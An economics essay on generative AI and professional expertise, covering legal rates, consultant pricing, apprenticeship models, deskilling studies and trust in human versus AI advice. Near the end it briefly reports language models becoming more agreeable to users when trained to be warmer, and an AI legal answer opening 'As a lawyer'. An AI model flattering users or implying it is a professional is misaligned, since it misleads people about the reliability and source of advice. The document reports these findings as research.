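Both declines come from early data, though. Firms' new rates appear in invoices gradually over the year, so measured overall growth for 2025 rose from 3.5% in the first quarter to 5.6% by the end of the year. Another 2.1-point upward revision would erase the fall in drafting and review, but only about a fifth of the fall in associates' rates.

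### Whether AI explains the rise in rates

Legal rates were rising faster than inflation long before generative AI. Thomson Reuters found that worked rates were 61% above their 2006 level in 2019 and 122% above it by mid-2025, while demand was only 6% higher than in 2006. Rates grew by about 3.7% a year up to 2019 and about 5.5% a year since. They outpaced inflation by an average of 1.5 percentage points in 2010–2019 and 2.3 points after 2020. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) describes this year's increases as continuing a trend that began in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

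AI could still have contributed to the most recent increases, because the lead over inflation had grown to 4.6 points by the first half of 2025. But firms could charge more because demand grew, and Thomson Reuters attributes that growth in 2025 to tariffs, trade wars and upheaval in federal regulation, which sent companies to their lawyers for advice.

AI created work for lawyers in 2026. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers' hours rose by 4.8%, partly because companies needed advice on building data centres and raising money for AI projects. Any other investment boom would have had a similar effect, so this increase is not evidence that clients value human judgement more because AI answers are cheap.

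Some firms hoped to justify higher rates by using AI to do more in each hour. Thomson Reuters calls this argument unproven and found that firms' leaders were more worried about showing that their firms were still worth their current rates. The rate increases are also far too small to offset large reductions in hours. A 7.3% rise offsets only a 6.8% cut in hours. If AI cut a ten-hour brief to five hours, a lawyer charging $600 an hour would need to charge $1,200 to earn the same fee.

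Since 90% of corporate legal spending still goes through ordinary hourly billing, large time savings should have reduced the hours firms billed. Those hours grew instead, so either AI has saved little billable time or new work has replaced the hours it saved. Some of the hours saved may also be ones that clients weren't paying for. Firms collect only 85.6% of the worked value of associates' time, so AI can replace some of that time without reducing revenue.

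The division of work within firms doesn't suggest that AI has replaced junior lawyers either. Arvizu reports that in the second quarter of 2026 associates' hours rose by 4.3%, while the hours of equity partners, the senior lawyers who own the firm, fell by 1.2%. The opposite would be more likely if AI were mainly replacing junior work and making senior judgement more valuable. These figures only cover hours worked, so firms could still be recruiting fewer new graduates.

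Hourly rates are also a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of work. In the earlier example, the price of a report fell by 80% while the expert's hourly rate stayed at $100. Legal work could be getting cheaper in the same way, and the rate surveys would not show it. Flat fees, a set price for a whole job, would show this more directly, but they are not spreading. Ambrogi (2026), in *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*, reports that among small and midsize firms, those billing only by the hour outnumber those charging only flat fees by nearly five to one, and that flat fees became less common over the past year.

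The rate data show that AI has not yet made lawyers' time cheap, but they are much weaker evidence that AI has made it more valuable.

### KPMG's own audit

Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the company that coordinates the national firms of KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, KPMG argued in 2025 that AI would make the audit cheaper and threatened to switch auditors if Grant Thornton did not cut its fee substantially. The fee fell from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025, a 14% drop in dollars, though KPMG would have paid in sterling.

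Grant Thornton's licence didn't stop KPMG from bargaining over the audit fee, because KPMG could ask another auditor to sign its accounts, even though it couldn't ask an AI system. KPMG also knew better than almost any other client how much work an audit takes and what AI can do in one. Most companies would find it harder to tell whether a quoted fee was too high.

We can't tell how much of the cut was due to AI. KPMG also made two arguments that didn't depend on AI: its accounts were fairly simple, and Grant Thornton, after several years as its auditor, knew the business well enough to work faster.

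Other clients were not getting similar reductions. A survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries it covered. Accounting firms were investing heavily in AI at the time and may have spent their savings on it or kept them as profit. KPMG told the Financial Times that AI systems can add costs as well as efficiencies, and that their main effect on audits would probably be better quality. Grant Thornton said that its fees reflect the cost of its people and technology and could change as those costs do.

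### Consultants and payment by result

A company that wants a new computer system or a market study can hire any consultant it likes or do the work itself. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes companies that use AI to do more of this work themselves. Bayer has 30 AI agents helping to code and test a new business system, and aims to use far fewer consultants to install it. Several executives said ChatGPT or Claude could produce, in a fraction of the time, a market research report almost as good as one from McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group.

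The research firm Source Global estimates that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8% more than in 2025, partly because they want advice on AI. But the share of clients who expect to use the Big Four accounting firms more over the next year fell from 80% to 55%. Some large banks have already cut their consulting spending, UniCredit by 24% in the first half of 2026 and Société Générale by 9%.

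The software company SAP says changes to its products, including AI, will cut the cost of outside consultants by up to 50%. Aiman Ezzat, who runs the consultancy Capgemini, disputes that figure but agrees that installing SAP's software has become cheaper. He says the industry has always needed fewer people over time to do the same work, and that Capgemini would need three or four times its present staff if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. Capgemini's revenue could survive those savings because clients found other work for it. Experts need the same elastic demand if AI is to leave them better off.

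The Irish Times reported that top consultancies froze starting salaries as AI threatened their "pyramid" model, in which many juniors work under a few partners. With inflation at 3%, a one-year freeze cuts the real value of a starting salary by about 3%. At US law firms, by contrast, spending per associate rose by 3.8% in 2025.

Clients are also trying to change how much they pay and how they are billed. The drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed its advisers to charge less, or to replace hourly billing with fixed prices or fees that depend on results. Greg Meyers, its chief digital and technology officer, is happy for consultants to earn higher profit margins as long as the company shares in the savings. He also says "it has never been easier to take that work in-house".

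An example shows why a consultancy and its client might both agree to a fixed price. Suppose the consultancy charges $200 an hour for a 1,000-hour project and pays its staff $140 an hour. AI then halves the hours and costs $5,000 to run.

| Pricing | Client pays | Consultancy's costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, before AI | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
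| Fixed price of $160,000, with AI | $160,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 |

Under hourly billing, AI cuts the consultancy's profit by more than half, so it has little reason to use AI well. With a fixed price of $160,000, the client pays $40,000 less than before AI and the consultancy makes $25,000 more profit. The extra profit lasts only until other consultancies have the same tools and bid for the next project. A competitor could bid $100,000 and still make a profit of $25,000.

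Payment by result can protect a consultancy from that competition if it is better at the work. Suppose the client pays $80,000 whatever happens and another $120,000 if the project succeeds. A consultancy that succeeds two times in three earns $160,000 on average, the same as under the fixed price, while one that succeeds one time in three earns $120,000. In Source Global's survey, only a third of clients called an IT project run by outside advisers wholly successful, so many consultancies would have reason to prefer the fixed price.

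A consultancy's willingness to tie its fee to a project's success signals ability, because weaker consultancies are less likely to succeed. AI can't weaken this signal as it weakened application letters, unless it also makes weak and strong consultancies' projects equally likely to succeed. The client and consultancy must still agree on what counts as success, which is easier for a system that must process a certain number of orders than for advice on strategy. A project can also fail because of the client's own mistakes, and a consultancy that takes on that risk will charge for it.

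## How future experts are trained when AI does junior work

In many professions, people become experts by first doing routine work for an expert. Junior lawyers review contracts and junior bankers build spreadsheets, usually for less pay than the work is worth to the firm, and they learn the trade in return. AI can now do much of this work. Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has already fallen, so professions may be training too few people to replace their current experts.

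### Why firms train people who can leave

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills a worker could use elsewhere, because a competitor can hire the worker once the training ends. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that professional firms got round this by charging clients for juniors' work. A law firm could bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covered the cost of the associate's training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training itself and hope that the trainee stays.

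Before generative AI, Garicano and Rayo's *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013) modelled a bargain in which an expert trains a novice who has no money and can leave at any time with what they have learned. The expert therefore teaches gradually, and the novice hands over everything they produce until the training ends.

Suppose the interest rate is 15% and a trainee could already produce $100,000 a year working alone. Staying another year costs the trainee that $100,000, so it is worthwhile only if the trainee learns enough to produce at least $15,000 more every year afterward, which is worth $100,000 at 15% interest. The trainee's output therefore has to grow by at least 15% a year.

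A longer training period gives the expert more years of the trainee's output, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. If *F* is the yearly output of a fully trained person, *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years the trainee works for the expert, the expert's return in first-year money is

*n* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*n*

This is highest when the trainee starts at about 37% of full productivity (*F* ÷ *e*, where *e* is Euler's number). The expert gives away that much at the start and sells the rest, which takes seven years at 15% interest.

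*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models training when AI takes over the simplest work. A trainee is useful only after learning enough to outperform the AI. The effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI, because the expert would have started the trainee above AI's level anyway. If it is below *e*, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start and has less left to sell.

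### When a firm still hires a trainee

Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $200,000 a year beyond a basic salary, and recruiting and teaching a trainee costs the firm $350,000, mostly in senior lawyers' time. The table shows the formula's results at 15% interest.

| | Output needed to beat AI | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's return | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
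| Before AI | None | $200,000 | – | 7 | $526,000 | $176,000 |
| AI does junior work | $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.33 | 2 | $302,000 | −$48,000 |
| AI also helps experts | $150,000 | $300,000 | 2 | 4 | $686,000 | $336,000 |
| AI helps experts a lot | $150,000 | $450,000 | 3 | 7 | $1,184,000 | $834,000 |

In the second row, the firm stops hiring trainees, even though each would have produced $200,000 a year for decades. In the third, the firm hires although the ratio is below *e*. A ratio above *e* guarantees that AI has not made training less profitable, but training can also be profitable at a lower ratio, depending on what it costs. In Garicano (2025, in *AI and the Future of Talent*), the risk of collapse is likewise greatest when bringing in a new trainee is expensive.

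Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor, which rises as AI takes over simple work, and the ceiling, which rises as AI makes experts more productive. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a company could estimate its position by dividing what an expert produces with AI by what AI produces alone. This ratio approaches 1 as AI gets closer to doing the expert's whole job.

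### Learning from worse teachers

A profession can also lose expertise without losing any junior jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models people who are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill. A project involves *N* units of routine work. Machines do *I* of them, so each expert who runs a project needs *N* − *I* novices. Ide assumes this number is above 1. Since every generation is the same size, only the best 1 ÷ (*N* − *I*) of experts have any novices.

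If a project needs five novices, the top 20% of experts train all the novices. If automation cuts the number to four, each of those experts lets one novice go, and the next 5% of experts hire them. Everyone still has a job, and output rises because machines are more productive than novices and more experts are running projects. But a fifth of novices now learn from worse teachers, and they pass on less when they become experts.

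In the long run, skill in the model follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far more skilled than the rest. Average skill is then multiplied in each generation by

(*N* − *I*)^(1 ÷ *α*)

where a lower *α* (alpha) means more people at the very top. If *α* is 5, going from five novices to four reduces growth from 38% to 32% a generation. Had automation raised output by 10% at first, that gain would be gone by the third generation.

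The best experts might keep their fifth novice if novices could pay for the place. But novices have no savings, and they can't borrow because lenders can't repossess expertise if a borrower defaults. They can pay only by accepting a lower wage, which can't fall below zero.

AI could also have the opposite effect by saving experts' time. If each top expert could supervise one and a half projects with four novices each, they would train six people instead of five, and skill would grow faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence includes only anecdotal reports of graduates moving to mid-tier firms. The idea that juniors learn from the people around them has firmer support. In a study Ide cites, younger engineers at a Fortune 500 company got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

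### What people learn when AI helps

Trainees who do get a job may learn less from it if AI does the difficult parts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

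The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people need for checking AI's work. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. Scores varied widely with how people used the chatbot:

| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
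|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure whether the gap lasted. Newer coding agents need fewer questions from the user than chatbots do, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

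*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a larger randomised experiment, in which 191 people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and 163 without one. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily, although they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty. Losing the assistant suddenly may have discouraged them, so the result may overstate the difference in ability between the two groups.

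Most junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, only about matters such as business rules and system design. That could free seniors to supervise more people, as in Ide's optimistic case, but it could also leave them unaware of what their juniors don't understand. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out that a memo written with AI can look the same as one a junior struggled to write alone.

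### Whether doctors lose skill

Existing experts might lose skill by relying on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

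The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season could explain part of the fall. For instance, if doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the detection rate without AI would drop even if nobody had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found a fall, but they could not rule out the effects of others.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

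| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. AI had helped them while they used it but had not measurably improved their skills. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. The Norwegian confidence intervals rule out a fall that large for either group, but they don't rule out a fall of 20%.

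Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss could affect patients when a doctor who normally uses AI has to work without it for a day.

Neither study covers doctors who used AI from the beginning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who started with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it included only six endoscopists.

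### AI as a tutor, and new kinds of junior job

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists several studies in which AI helped the least experienced most. In one, of 5,179 customer support agents, AI passed on the methods of the best agents, and novices became 34% more productive. But people can do better work with AI without learning to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI gave consultants technical abilities that disappeared when they lost access to it.

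A randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggested questions and explanations to human tutors while they taught, gives better evidence of learning. According to The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff*, tutors gave away the answer less often, and their students became more likely to master the topic, especially if the tutor's earlier ratings were low. The students still had to work out the answer, as did the programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's chatbot only about concepts.

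Most AI products don't work this way. *Borrowed expertise* reports that students ask for solutions rather than hints, and predicts that they will abandon any product that refuses to give them solutions. An employer could require juniors to try a task before consulting AI, but it would pay for the slower work and might then lose the trainee to a competitor, the same problem Becker described.

Soundararajan proposes in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* that organisations redesign junior roles so that AI supports learning. Garicano suggests that universities teach more of what people need to supervise AI, and that competing firms share the cost of training. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certain kinds of certified training. In the earlier example, a $50,000 grant would be enough to get the firm in the second row to hire. Trainees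 could instead agree to work for lower pay after their training, but the firm would need some way to stop them leaving. None of this yet shows that redesigned junior jobs produce experts as good as those the old jobs produced.

### When a shortage raises experts' pay

Suppose clients buy 1,000 hours of expert work a year at $100 an hour, and the supply then falls to 800 hours because too few new experts were trained. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the hourly rate rises to $156. The remaining experts earn 56% more, and clients pay $125,000 instead of $100,000 for a fifth less work. Clients would be worse off, even though the rise in pay would look like evidence that expertise had become more valuable.

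If AI can do two hours of judgement for $27, as in the earlier example, clients won't pay an expert $156 an hour, however few experts remain. A shortage raises pay only where clients still need a person. That need may be greatest when AI is usually right. *Borrowed expertise* describes an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did about 19 percentage points worse than those without it on a task the model could not solve, because they followed its wrong answers. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but people with little training may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

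Higher pay for experts would also raise the ceiling in Garicano and Rayo's model and make training profitable again, but new experts would take years to train. Firms therefore have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano said an autonomous AI lawyer would bring a sudden jump. A trainee who starts a seven-year apprenticeship in 2026 will finish in 2033. If AI can do senior work unsupervised by then, much of that training will have been wasted. If it can't, firms that stopped training in 2026 will be short of experts, and training new ones will take until about 2040.

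## Whether people trust human experts or AI for advice

Clients often cannot judge how good advice is, so what they will pay an expert depends partly on how much they trust experts and AI. Their trust may not match the quality of the advice either gives.

People can show trust in an adviser by saying so, following the advice or paying for it, and they can do one without the others. Suppose a client thinks a lawyer has a 95% chance of being right about a contract and an AI has a 90% chance, and a mistake would cost $2,000. The client trusts the lawyer more, but the extra five percentage points are worth only $100. If the lawyer charges $300 and the AI almost nothing, the client will use the AI, and would hire the lawyer only if a mistake would cost more than $6,000. Most experiments ask people what they think of advice, so they provide less evidence about what people would pay for it.

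### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Psychologists measure how closely people follow advice by asking for an estimate, giving them advice and then asking again. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a homeowner guesses that a house is worth $400,000, hears a valuation of $460,000 and settles on $418,000, they have moved $18,000 of the $60,000 towards the valuation, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. People typically move 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate. They would usually be more accurate if they moved halfway, because two people's errors partly cancel out.

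*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guess. The estimate was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people. They also moved further toward the algorithm's advice when predicting songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and how much one stranger would like another (38% against 26%).

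The human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary participants, so the results show that people prefer an algorithm to strangers' guesses, but not whether they prefer it to a professional's opinion. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. When participants were asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople, who gave it more weight.

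Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had earlier found people avoiding an algorithm that forecast better than they did. Participants in five studies predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model's forecasts and its mistakes were less likely to choose it, and this was usually true even of those who had seen it do better than the human. In the airline task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Choosing the human cost participants a little money. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38.

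These findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were willing to use the model before they saw it make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on accuracy. If the same holds for language models, clients will probably turn away from AI where its mistakes are easy to see, such as when a program fails to run. They may never discover the mistakes in much of its medical and legal advice.

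### The same medical advice with different labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short online consultations on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. Some were told the answers came from a physician, some from AI, and some from both working together.

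When people thought AI was involved, they rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, but just as easy to understand. In the second of the two experiments, with 1,230 people in the UK, they also said they would be less willing to follow the advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random person who saw the physician's label would be more willing to follow the advice than a random person who saw the AI label, where 50% would mean no difference.

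Reis and colleagues also let people save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About 19% saved it when they thought the advice came from a physician, 19% when they thought it came from AI and 23% when they thought it came from both. These differences were not statistically significant. So people rated AI's advice lower but were about as interested in trying the AI service. Saving a link takes little effort, though, and many people may have just been curious.

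*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,502 American adults that still found a human advantage. Participants read advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or ChatGPT. They rated its credibility at 3.53 out of 5 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also rated whether the patient should follow the advice on a four-point scale, and those ratings averaged 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22. The nurse's lead over the AI nurse was about 10% of the scale's range for credibility but only 5% for following the advice.

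Describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't improve people's ratings of it. The human nurse's advantage varied between people. People who were more sceptical of doctors and more confident about managing their own health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18).

### Legal advice with and without the lawyer's name

Unlike the medical experiments, which changed only the label on the same text, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice written by lawyers with advice written by AI. Three lawyers and GPT-4o answered the same 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

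| | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they preferred the AI's advice to the lawyers'. Showing the source raised the lawyers' rating by 0.56 points and the AI's by 0.19. The difference of about 0.37 points removed most of the AI's lead. The evidence that the label helped lawyers more is weak, because the result was only just statistically significant.

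The comparison was unfair to lawyers in some ways. Three of the AI's answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which could mislead people who did not know the source. The lawyers were unpaid and wrote short answers without asking the client anything, while a paying client can expect questions and a longer explanation. In a third experiment, which left out those opening phrases, 110 people could tell the lawyers' answers from the AI's better than chance. People in the earlier experiments may therefore have partly recognised the AI's writing and preferred it anyway.

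### What people would hand over to AI agents

AI agents can give advice and also carry out tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want done by an agent capable of doing all of them. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each area of life. The average preferences are on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), and the prices are what people said they would pay for an automated service.

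| Area | Average preference | Would hand over the whole task | Median one-off price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% | $6.50 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% | $5 |

People were most willing to pay for help with work, perhaps because it may save them more money, although they wanted AI to do less of their work than of their travel planning. Opinions on personal finance were divided. In about 17% of answers, people would give an agent the whole task, but in 19% they would give it none, the second-highest share after mental health. People worried about privacy as much for finance as for mental health, but these worries did not predict how much they would delegate in the statistical model, which adjusted for trust and other factors.

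In one survey, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and AI working together. Everyone surveyed had used AI before, and more than half used language models every day, so the general public may trust AI less.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task than people who hadn't, after adjustment for other differences. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite, but people who dislike AI are less likely to try it, and those who had used it may have noticed few of its mistakes.

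Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many people want a human to stay involved, but that human is often the user. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before booking. Only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to keep control in this way, though about two-thirds included a request for AI to help or work alongside the user. If people check AI's work themselves, their preference for human involvement does not create work for professionals.

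### Emotional support

A preference for human involvement for its own sake should be easiest to find in emotional support, where part of the value may come from knowing that somebody cares. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. AI wrote all the messages, but people found them more empathetic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. People who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human message also felt less supported by it.

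Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in these studies were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer at once. This suggests a real preference for hearing from a person, but it doesn't show how much money they would pay to do so.

In the first study in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 152 participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. For each situation, they chose to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and then rated it. Each reply was accurately labeled as human or AI. Participants chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies higher.

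The human replies in that study came from five undergraduates, so the comparison may have favored AI. But the pattern was the same in a later study with replies selected for quality, some from trained crisis responders, and in another where people described their own experiences. Another weakness is that people rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings came more from people who were open to it.

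People may have chosen humans because they preferred a person, whatever the quality of the reply. This explanation is more plausible here than in the medical experiments, because participants in the first three studies made 16 or 20 choices each, and anyone who tried both sources could compare them. They might still have chosen humans because they expected better replies. A preference for a person also suggests, in answer to Restrepo's question about the AI therapist, that many people would probably insist on a human if both were free.

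People sometimes prefer AI's messages even when they know AI wrote them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to other people's experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of expert crisis responders, and they still preferred AI's replies to human ones when they knew who had written each. But they were judging messages to someone else, and they may care less about the source than a person who needs support would.

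### When experts use AI themselves

The evidence suggests that people who value human expertise are not pleased to find that a doctor also uses AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician. Some read that the physician used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and others read nothing about AI.

| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
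|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every use of AI lowered every rating, and the differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. Even administrative AI, which need not affect medical decisions, made people less willing to book an appointment. Reis and colleagues similarly found that adding a physician to AI did not raise the ratings above those for AI alone.

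Even before ChatGPT, people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person, according to a 2013 study cited by Dietvorst and colleagues. Schneiders and colleagues cite a more recent study of 1,183 people who preferred a doctor working alone to a doctor with AI, but preferred either to AI alone. An expert who discloses AI use may therefore lose some, but not all, of the advantage human experts have over AI.

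Wheeler and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, trusted a human and AI working together as much as a human working alone. They were experienced AI users, and they rated both options for the same task, which may have led them to think about what each could contribute. In the physician experiment, mentioning AI may have made people wonder what the doctor was no longer doing. That suspicion could fade once patients assume all doctors use AI.

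For now, experts have a reason to use AI without telling clients. If clients come to suspect this, they could also lose trust in experts who do not use AI, as happened to freelancers on Freelancer.com who wrote their own application letters. Patients who avoid doctors because they use AI may also get worse care, since AI can improve doctors' work, as it did in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

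### Whether trust follows accuracy

Experts could earn more by being right more often if people trusted advice in proportion to its accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into more and less accurate ones. 96 people without medical expertise rated some of the answers without knowing who had written them.

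| | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Average trust was a little higher for the more accurate AI answers, but people trusted the less accurate ones about as much as they trusted doctors. Differences in their willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. The less accurate group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were wrong. Today's models make fewer errors than GPT-3, but the result suggests that patients are poor at spotting the remaining errors.

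Labels affected physicians' ratings too. They rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors' when they didn't know the source, but lower when they did. Different physicians took part in the two comparisons, so some of the change could reflect who was judging. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports that licensed mental health clinicians could not tell experts' psychological advice from AI's, but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Clinicians seem to judge such advice partly by its supposed source, but they may also have guessed that an expert wrote the answers they liked.

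Plausibility can matter more than accuracy. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, some of the advice was correct but surprising, such as telling a patient with chest discomfort to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. People found surprising advice less credible whether it came from a nurse or from AI. Surprising advice was rated 0.20 points lower than expected advice for a question about diet and 0.48 points lower for the one about chest discomfort. The latter difference was larger than the nurse's overall lead over either AI.

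An adviser who tells clients what they expect may seem more credible than one who corrects them. This is a problem for experts, because advice is most useful when it changes what a client would have done. AI could become the adviser that tells clients what they expect. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to agree with users.

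In one of the legal questions, a man's son or daughter asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI repeated that name and discussed obstruction of the road. The lawyer identified the likely law as the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what it prohibits. A client who doesn't know the law could find either answer convincing, and Schneiders and colleagues measured people's confidence in acting on such answers, not whether the answers were right.

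### How many people ask AI, and what they would pay

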